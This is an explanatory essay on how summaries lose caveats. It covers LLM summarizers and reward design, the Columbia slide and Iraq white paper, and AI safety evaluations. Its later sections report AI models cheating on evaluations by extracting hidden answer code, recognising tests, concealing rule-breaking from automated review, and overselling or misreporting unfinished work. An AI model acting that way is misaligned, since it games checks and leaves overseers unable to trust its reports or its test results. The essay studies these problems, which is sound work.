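Thelwall points out that a model could also use a paper's topic, not just its wording, to judge certainty, for instance by treating mathematical claims as more certain. Models can misjudge scope too. Peters and colleagues found that two chatbots interpreted generics more broadly than people do. If a checker interprets a generic in the source as a claim about everyone, it won't flag a summary that says "everyone".

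One way to test a checker is to give it texts with known qualifiers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes artificial finance texts for this purpose, in which every claim has a qualifier such as a region, a period or a group of clients. In one example, adoption of digital advice tools rose 12 percent among retail clients in one region in one quarter, and a summary might say only that adoption rose 12 percent. However, GPT-4.1 decides which summary claims match the text, so a checker could score well by making the same mistakes as GPT-4.1.

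### Keeping the source's own words

A summarizer could copy the important qualifiers word for word instead of rephrasing them. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging paraphrases. But the search can't confirm that the quotation is complete. *Newsweek*, for example, started a quotation just after the words "favor the hypothesis".

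The closest test involved software that stores notes for AI agents. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two products that rewrote tentative remarks as standalone facts dropped the hedge every time, while a program that stored the remarks verbatim always kept it. The scenarios were few and artificial, and none involved summaries of science.

Another proposal is a template with required fields for the participants, the comparison, the duration and the main limitation. An empty field is easy to spot, so a template could catch omissions that a sentence-by-sentence comparison misses. Neither the 2025 audit nor the rewriting experiments tested such a template. A model could fill the limitation field with something useless, such as "more research is needed".

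A separate field may not be enough. Kwon found that models often ignored an "unverified" label attached to a firm statement, but usually became more cautious when the statement itself contained a hedge. In the 2014 trial with clinicians, adding a limitations section to an abstract without changing its conclusion had no detectable effect. A template would probably work better if the summarizer had to use the template's contents in the main claim, as in the claim about nurses who "chose to nap".

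### Training models to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues also propose remedies they did not test. Developers could include examples of good rewrites in the prompt, or train a model on rewrites that preserve certainty. They could also generate several versions and have a checker reject those that change the certainty.

The last idea would fail more often than a simple calculation implies. If 40 percent of rewrites are distorted and each attempt is independent, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. But attempts at the same sentence aren't independent, because some sentences are harder to rewrite faithfully than others. The checker would also make mistakes when choosing between versions.

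Existing work on training mostly concerns the model's own certainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to hedge their answers to questions when they are unsure. A summary should convey the researchers' certainty, which may differ from the model's. Even if this training worked perfectly, a model that is confident that a drug works could still remove the "may" from a trial's tentative conclusion.

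Models also don't use hedges consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. When a model used a particular hedge, such as "I think", its estimated confidence varied from one set of questions to another. This is another reason to keep the source's hedge instead of asking the model to choose a new one.

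Training can also reward the loss of hedges by accident. *SUMONE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that summarizes an AI agent's history. A model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary, and a judge scores the result. The reward for a summary S is

R(S) = Q(S) − λ|S| / L,

where Q(S) measures how accurate and complete the reconstruction is, |S| is the summary's length, L is the maximum length, and λ sets the penalty for length. Deleting "may" shortens the summary by about one unit, so it raises the reward by λ/L unless Q falls by more than that. If the judge accepts "the drug lowers risk" as a match for "the drug may lower risk", Q doesn't fall, and training favours the shorter and firmer version.

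One option that Belem and colleagues propose is to add a penalty for changes in certainty. The penalty would have to count changes in both directions. If it applied only to the average change, a model could avoid it by weakening as many claims as it strengthened, which is roughly what happened with the prompt to preserve certainty. The judge would also have to be reliable, because a model trained on its scores would learn the judge's mistakes.

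## Two official inquiries into summaries that lost their caveats

Two official inquiries come closer to a situation that none of the experiments with readers tested, in which people had to approve something dangerous after a short briefing. The investigators could compare the short version with the fuller evidence behind it. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 concerned a danger that came to look smaller as its caveats dropped out, while the inquiry into US intelligence on Iraq concerned one that came to look more certain.

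### The *Columbia* slide

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA, the US space agency, and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out whether the damage could let hot gas into the wing on re-entry. They used Crater, a formula that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found that the formula was based on tests with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. In those tests Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it "conservative".

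For the foam strike, Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because the formula had overpredicted in the small tests and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The first reason holds only if the formula also overpredicts for a piece of foam hundreds of times larger, and nobody had tested that.

Boeing's engineers put the test evidence on one slide. The table gives the slide's main lines in order. "SOFI" stands for spray-on foam insulation, and the "ramp" is the part of the tank the foam came from.

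| Wording on the slide | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Title: "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | In tests, the formula predicted deeper damage than occurred |
| "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | The same point again |
| "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | Foam can get through the coating if it is heavy and fast enough |
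| "once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" | Foam that gets through can do a lot of harm |
| "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | The tests did not cover a strike like this one |
| "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The foam was 640 times larger than the test piece |

The figure of 1,920 cubic inches matches the larger of two early estimates of the foam's size (20 × 16 × 6 inches). The board later put the volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the test size.

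The slide's last two lines remove the basis for its title. Crater erred on the safe side within the range of its tests, but nobody knew how accurate it was outside that range. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information whose analysis the board printed, suggested a different headline: "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also complained that "significant" and "significantly" appear five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable difference to a 640-fold one. The slide spread 11 simple sentences over six levels of headings and bullets and put the comparison of volumes at the bottom.

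### From the briefing to the minutes

The team presented its work on 24 January to Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece far larger than those in its database. They concluded that their analysis did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a danger to the shuttle and its crew. Engineers who attended thought that managers took this to mean the analysis had proved there was no such issue.

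The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later, McCormack summarized it in about three minutes for the Mission Management Team, the managers who ran the flight, without showing them the slides. Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by email, so some managers may have seen them that way.

McCormack passed on some caveats, telling the managers that the analysis was not complete and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. He didn't mention that the tests had used much smaller pieces. He then reported no safety-of-flight issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", and McCormack answered "Right", although her version no longer limited the claim to the work done so far.

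Soon after the meeting, an engineering log gave the "bottom line" that there "appears to be" no safety-of-flight issue, only some tile repairs after landing. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the assessment team, worried about this. On the Sunday, he wrote to McCormack and others that they had given Ham the impression that the engineers had finished every case. The transcript shows that McCormack had told her otherwise, but only in a clause before his conclusion. He corrected the impression on Monday, by which time the team had finished the last case and again found no safety-of-flight issue.

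The managers treated the strike as a repair job and never obtained images of the wing. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

### How much the slide explains

People who retell the story often blame the slide more than the board did. A popular blog post, McDreeamie Musings' *Death by PowerPoint*, is subtitled "the slide that killed seven people". The board wrote that it was easy to understand how a senior manager "might read" the slide and miss the danger, which is a judgement about a possible reader. It called NASA's habit of using slides instead of technical papers "an illustration" of poor technical communication.

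Its explanation of the accident was much broader. Information gets "rolled-up", or abbreviated and simplified, as it rises through an organization. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its launch schedule and had come to treat foam strikes as normal. It expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger when it should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe. Nobody on the management team asked a technical question or requested a written analysis.

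The order of events also makes it hard to blame the slide. The board found that on 17 January, before any analysis had started, programme managers shared their belief that the strike posed no safety issue. Two days before the briefing, they turned down the engineers' request for images. The night before the briefing, a flight director wrote to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". A better title could not have prevented any of this, though it might have given managers a reason to reconsider.

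The slide also dealt with the wrong part of the wing, the tiles. The foam had broken a panel on the leading edge, which is made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC). Tufte's note on the slide attributes the loss to tile damage.

For the panels, the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, that predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, the debris hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam would not go through because it is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but the board found that nobody analyzed the panels further. At the managers' meeting, McCormack reported that "we don't see any issue if it hit the RCC". Losing the caveat about extrapolating from ice to foam mattered more than losing the better-known one about volume, because the foam did breach a panel.

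### Objections to Tufte's reading

In *Managing Three Mediation Effects that Influence PowerPoint Deck Authoring* (2009), Farkas objected to Tufte's analysis of the *Columbia* slide, arguing that the slide has an unusually deep hierarchy, that its author controlled that hierarchy, and that people can obscure information in any medium. He also thought Tufte largely ignored what a presenter says aloud, which normally supplies the detail a slide leaves out.

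The point about speech is only partly right here. The engineers stressed the uncertainties aloud, but this didn't help the managers who weren't in the room, and a slide circulated by email has no speaker to explain it. Farkas agrees with Tufte that slides should not replace reports. He also describes how an author can lose caveats to the slide's layout by deleting a word like "somewhat" or "partly" to fit a bullet point on one line.

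Other critics showed that the software did not dictate the wording. IEEE Professional Communication Society's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) describes a redesign of the slide, also made in PowerPoint, by the firm Communication Partners. The new version presents the evidence as three experiments and makes clear that the testing was insufficient to support claims about the shuttle's safety. This fairly answers the criticism of PowerPoint, but the redesigners knew how the flight had ended, so they knew which line to put at the top.

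Design Observer (2003) complained that Tufte "again wants to blame bad information design", as he had after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Tufte writes in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports* that the *Columbia* board and a later review group both found PowerPoint an inappropriate tool for engineering reports, presentations and documentation. The board made a narrower objection in its passage on the slide, criticizing the use of slides in place of technical papers. Tufte is more careful about the accident itself, writing that better analysis and decisions during the flight "might have yielded rescue efforts".

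For summaries in general, the gap between the slide's title and its last line matters more than the argument about software, because the title would have been just as misleading at the top of a typed memo.

### The Iraq estimate and its white paper

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such an estimate is meant to be the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. They also issued an unclassified white paper for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined both.

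The clearest example is in an article reposted by Global Policy Forum. The estimate read, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin, and VX", all chemical weapons. The white paper cut "We assess that", so the sentence began "Baghdad has begun renewed production". It also left out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The committee concluded that changes like these had turned assessments into statements of fact and misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

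According to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the white paper left out dissents as well as caveats and hedged language. One omitted dissent was the Air Force's objection to the view that Iraq was probably building drones to deliver biological weapons.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, officials told the committee's staff that the paper would represent the whole government, so "we" no longer fitted, and that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons". That explains why the writers removed "we", but they could have written "US intelligence agencies assess" instead. It doesn't explain why they cut the sentence about having little information.

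These were intelligence judgements, not experimental results. *Columbia*'s engineers could state how far the foam was outside the range they had tested, whereas "we assess" only marks a conclusion as an inference from incomplete reports. An experienced official would know this, but a member of the public might not have understood it even if the phrase had been kept.

Restoring every caveat would have made the white paper faithful to the estimate, but its claims would still not have been warranted. Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. The committee also found that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers, despite the estimate's many qualifiers.

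The white paper can't be blamed for the 2003 invasion either. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later Senate report which found that some of the Bush administration's inaccurate statements about Iraq's weapons were not based on the agencies' judgements.

### What the cases share and what they can't prove

In both cases someone had written down the missing qualifier, but readers of the short version had little reason to look for it. They could not tell from "No safety-of-flight issue" that the analysis involved a ratio of 640 to 1, or from "Baghdad has begun renewed production" that the evidence was thin. A reference to the full analysis would have helped NASA's managers only if something in the summary had made them want to open it, since they could already have asked for the slides and seen the ratio within minutes. The public could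 not have checked the white paper even with a reference, because the estimate was secret.

Inquiries like these can't show how often a lost caveat does harm, because governments hold them after disasters. The board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images. Before *Columbia*, those flights landed safely, and NASA took that as evidence that foam was harmless. Someone who studied only the earlier briefings might have concluded that leaving out the doubts did no harm.

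Hindsight also affects which caveat seems important. The engineers were unsure about the foam's size, where it hit, the angle and the one case they had not finished, and a manager on that Friday had no obvious way to know which doubt mattered most. The board tried to allow for this by reconstructing how the evidence had looked at the time, and acknowledged that some weak signals looked like warnings only in retrospect. Hindsight also affects how people judge the Iraq sentences. If inspectors had found large chemical stockpiles, the white paper would have been just as unfaithful to the estimate, but few people would have gone back to compare them.

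The lost caveats were one of several failures. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before, had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam, and did not consult the more experienced team in California. Spaceflight Now reproduces the finding that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage to the heat shield. Better wording would not have fixed the model, and it might not have changed the decision. The day before the briefing, a NASA tile expert had told Rocha that if the tiles were severely damaged, "nothing could be done".

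## How a tentative AI safety result could become a confident reassurance

AI developers also have to decide whether to approve risky steps, such as releasing a new model or letting it work with less supervision. The test results behind such a decision can fill a system card, the long document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. An executive or official may read only a short summary, possibly written by an LLM.

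### What the qualifiers in a safety result rule out

Many reassuring safety results report something that a model did not do in a test. "We found no sign of X" describes a search, while "X is absent" describes the model, and the gap between them depends on how likely the search was to find X. Suppose that before the test there was a chance p that a model had a dangerous ability. The test would detect the ability with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability is

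p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain ability. If a test that would detect the ability nine times in ten finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2 percent. If the test would detect it only three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 15 percent. In either case, a summarizer could accurately write that testers found no sign of the ability. Readers need the qualifiers to judge how likely the test was to detect it.

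- **Elicitation** is the effort testers make to draw out an ability. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with better instructions, more tools or more attempts, so "it failed in our setup" is a narrower claim than "it can't do this".
- **Awareness of the test** matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment.
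- **Statistical power** is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A small study can easily miss a real effect.

Other qualifiers limit which model and which danger a result covers. An early version of a model may behave differently from the one the developer releases. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement for these threat models". Those threat models were rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control, and the automation of AI research. Shortening this to "METR found the model low-risk" would extend the judgement to other dangers, such as help with building weapons.

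### One trial at three lengths

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or the internet plus LLMs for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

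A careful summarizer with room for a paragraph could write the first version below. The other two are what might remain after further cuts.

- Paragraph: "In a 2025 trial, 4 of 77 novices with LLMs completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that LLMs made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025."
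- Sentence: "A 2025 trial found no significant difference in how often novices completed laboratory tasks with and without LLMs."
- Headline: "AI gives novices no uplift in the lab"

"Uplift" is the field's word for the extra ability that a tool gives someone. Shortening "no significant difference" to "no uplift" drops the word "significant". The trial didn't detect a difference between the two groups, but the headline now claims that the groups were the same and that LLMs don't help.

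But much of the distortion came earlier, when the paragraph was cut to a sentence. That cut removed the interval and the remark about statistical power, so readers can't tell whether the test was thorough and found nothing or was too small to detect a problem. Many would then infer the headline's claim themselves, as most readers did with the accurate abstract about two invented back-pain drugs.

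The trial's main result rules out little. If two more people with LLMs had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the LLM group to finish. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group did. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2, which would mean roughly 12 percent of the LLM group finishing.

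By the formula above, someone who thought LLMs were equally likely to double the odds or do nothing should still put the chance of a doubling at about 39 percent after hearing only that the result was not significant. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, but they are far from showing no uplift.

Other results in the trial point towards a benefit. People with LLMs had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps at higher rates. The estimate of 1.4 comes from an analysis that the team added because so few people had finished, and it describes a hypothetical typical task. A summarizer who wanted a more alarming headline could use it to write "AI makes lab novices 40 percent more likely to succeed", but that would be just as unfaithful, because the interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success.

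The researchers' own wording also gets firmer between sections. In the results, they "did not observe a significant difference". In the discussion, they write that access to LLMs "did not improve completion", though they add in the same sentence that the low number of completions limits how informative this is. In the abstract, they conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. That conclusion is reasonable if it rests on the pooled analysis, but the main outcome alone doesn't support it. A model that summarized only the discussion could write "did not improve" and match its source.

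The headline also changes the tense. In the coffee study from the 2025 audit, moving from "did not" to "does not" was a minor change because coffee will be much the same next year, but AI models change within months. Companies released two new models during the trial, and the team gave participants access to both. The headline "AI gives no uplift" therefore extends the result to models that nobody in the trial used. Hong and colleagues warn that newer models and better tools may help more, and that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

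The elicitation was limited too. Participants had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. More skilled users might have got more help from the models, although heavy users did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

"Mid-2025 AI gave lab novices no clear boost" has eight words, the same as the faulty headline. It keeps the date, the past tense and some of the doubt. "Clear" is vague, and readers still wouldn't know that the trial was too small, but the claim that there was no effect is gone.

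### Three estimates for one model

A summary of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol could mislead by reporting a single number, even an accurate one. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

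| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (those attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. A summarizer could defend reporting only 11.3 hours because it comes from the standard method, but readers would think METR had measured the model and found it unremarkable. Even a time horizon without this problem needs qualifiers. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take.

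METR does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that it meets the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A summary that put "11.3 hours" next to "below the Critical threshold" would wrongly suggest that the conclusion came from that measurement.

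Another of METR's reassurances would be easy to misreport. OpenAI had found and shared cases of the model misbehaving fairly openly, and METR took this as a good sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. A later briefing that reported fewer incidents as good news would reverse this reasoning.

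METR describes the evaluation as independent, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but that readers still shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight the public can rely on. A summary saying "independent testers cleared the model" would omit both the approval requirement and METR's warning.

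Some journalists kept the main caveat and put it in their headlines, as in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). In this case, the caveat was the most interesting part of the story. It would be much harder to interest readers in a caveat such as "only 36 percent power."

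### One paper under two titles

Rewording a title can change both the scope and the certainty of a claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Another version of the paper, with the same authors and a nearly identical abstract, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized" and includes "reliably".

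The title with "Well-characterized" limits the claim to failures that public benchmarks can already measure. The title with "Reliably" instead claims more certainty and seems to cover alignment failures in general. It isn't clear which version came first, so the authors may have added a qualifier or dropped one. Each version also mixes cautious and confident wording. The text under the narrower title still claims that the agents "reliably" improve their scores, and on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Chen and colleagues use the "Reliably" title with a more careful abstract.

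That careful abstract describes the training methods as "largely preserving" the models' general ability. The other "Reliably" version says only "preserving", and Anthropic's web article on the work says "without degrading capabilities". The test behind these phrases used three benchmarks and rejected a method only if the trained model's whole 95 percent confidence interval on one of them lay below the original model's. A method that made a model slightly worse could still pass. Passing therefore showed only that there was no clear drop, while "without degrading" means there was no drop at all. "No uplift" overstates the result of the biology trial in the same way.

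The comparison with human researchers also needs caveats. Twenty-eight researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and they couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. According to a caption in Anthropic's article, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception "through iterative testing" and the researchers closed 20 percent. Repeating only the two percentages will make the agents look better than the experiment can show.

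### Correct results that add up to an overconfident assessment

Chen's team chose measurable failures partly because of a warning from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to trust a dangerous model, even without trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

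Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies. Someone then has to combine many such results into an overall assessment. Each result may be right within its stated uncertainty, but if the uncertainties share a cause, all the results can be wrong at once.

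Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Scheming looks unlikely if the papers are independent, but if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, scheming is much more likely than it looks.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% at the start, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose that after reading all ten, a reviewer still thinks there is a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%, or fifty times higher.

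This can happen even if all ten papers keep their caveats, but losing them would make the error harder to see. A careful reader of all ten papers will notice the shared assumption if each paper states it, but in one-line summaries that leave it out, the ten results would seem to have nothing in common. Someone summarizing one paper at a time would have no way of knowing that this was the caveat to keep.

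People make this kind of mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share the same training and so the same blind spots. Training on human approval also tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are mostly those they miss. The agents can produce so much work that reviewers feel pressure to rush. In most fields later work exposes a mistake, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

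The paper supports its argument with illustrations and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. It also acknowledges that forecasters and safety engineers already have to combine correlated evidence, sometimes using diagrams that show which results depend on each other. Using fewer, stronger experiments would make this simpler, but if an agent picks the key papers, people have to trust its choice.

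One remedy they suggest is to have agents condense a body of research into a few new outputs, then score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Like other rewards for short summaries, this could favour versions that leave out a finding's limits, such as "the model is honest" instead of "the model was honest on these tests".

Chen and colleagues respond that their setup avoids much of the danger because they judge fixes on benchmarks chosen in advance. That is a fair answer for the ten failures they studied, but it doesn't address the worry about combining evidence, since someone still has to decide what good scores on ten benchmarks imply about a model in real use. Their monitoring also flagged cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. In some of these, the agent concealed a rule-breaking step to get past an automated review.

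### AI systems that oversell their own work

If AI agents write the safety evidence, the first version may already be too favourable, as some research agents' reports on their own experiments have been. Bowkis and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, and found that they often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't.

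In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to merge the approaches of several agents that had worked separately on the same task, and to describe how they differed. One of the approaches was blatant cheating. A close reader could have worked this out from the summary, but it didn't flag the cheating, and he wasted time on the merged version. When he asked, the model told him immediately. The summary's fault was that it put too little emphasis on the most important fact, so a checker comparing it with its source might have found nothing false or missing.

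He also found that some write-ups had a limitations section that mentioned an unfinished part without making clear that the AI had skipped it. A system that only checked whether a write-up had caveats would have passed these.

AI reviewers helped, but they sometimes accepted the write-ups too, occasionally even when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A safety team that used one model to check another's report would have the same problem.

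This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledges that his unusually hard tasks make the problems more common and more visible. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar behaviour to persist in work that is very hard to check, as safety research often is.

One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, who works at an AI lab, accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but called it less frightening than what people had feared from models this capable. The commenter said that current models do not scheme, seek power or strategically cover up mistakes, and that they usually admit a mistake when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought it only modestly good news, since he had expected scheming to be very unlikely in models at this level. Another commenter reported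 that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was better at completing whole tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about scope. The lab employee called current models "pretty aligned" because they lack the worst faults, while Greenblatt called them "pretty misaligned" because they misreport their work. Either phrase would mislead a reader who didn't know which faults it covered. In a passage Greenblatt quotes, Anthropic's system card calls Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". If a summary leaves out those quoted words, readers lose the warning that some faults may lie outside the measurements, and those are the faults that worry Greenblatt.

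### Do the findings from medicine and news apply to safety approvals?

One search found no studies measuring how many caveats AI summaries of system cards or risk reports lose. The closest evidence is about a tool that automatically generates descriptions of AI benchmarks. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the tool checks that each description is accurate but not that it is complete, so an entry can pass even if it omits more central information. For safety approvals, the case that summaries lose caveats therefore rests on inference from other fields.

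The findings about how models reword text are the most likely to carry over to AI safety, because they don't depend on the reader. Radiology reports may be the best comparison with safety reports, since both often record that someone looked for a problem and didn't find it. Most models in the rewriting experiments tended to strengthen radiology claims, especially with repeated paraphrasing. But some recent GPT models weaken scientific claims, so a system card summary written by one of them might be too alarming.

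The findings about readers are harder to apply. People who approve an AI release may know the subject well, but the trials with doctors gave mixed evidence on whether expertise protects readers from overstatement. Experts in AI also may not ask about statistical power. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that outside specialists examine some AI safety evidence in detail. Their reviews could restore lost caveats if the people who approve the release read more than a summary of the review.

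Approvers can usually get the full report, unlike many people who read about a study in the news. This should help if they open it, but NASA's managers had little reason to look beyond the *Columbia* slide.

Developers' incentives may make the problem worse. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, so a trial that is too small works against it, whereas a developer that wants to release a model hopes the safety test will find nothing, which is more likely if the test is small or half-hearted. The qualifiers about power and elicitation are then the only signs that a reassuring result is weak, and the developer has the least reason to stress them. Greenblatt suspects that commercial incentives are one reason Anthropic's system cards described its models more favourably than his own experience suggested, though he also gives other explanations, including his unusual tasks. On the other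 side, developers have reasons to be careful, since a failure after release could lose them customers and bring in regulators, and other people gain attention or funding from alarming results.

False alarms also do harm. Suppose delaying a safe model does harm B, releasing a dangerous one does harm L, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous. Ignoring other considerations, release makes sense if pL is less than (1 − p)B. If L is 99 times B, the threshold for p is 1 percent. A summary that makes a 3 percent risk look like half a percent would change the decision, but one that makes a 0.8 percent risk look like 0.2 percent would not. As L grows relative to B, the threshold falls, and it matters more that summaries convey small probabilities correctly. The phrase "no sign of danger" doesn't show whether the risk is 3 percent or half a percent.

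By the same calculation, caveats that exaggerate the doubt are also harmful. A summary that made a 0.5 percent risk look like 3 percent would delay a model that was safe enough to release, possibly one useful for medicine or safety research. If every report came with the same long list of warnings, approvers would probably learn to skip the list, even when it included a warning that should have stopped them from approving the model.
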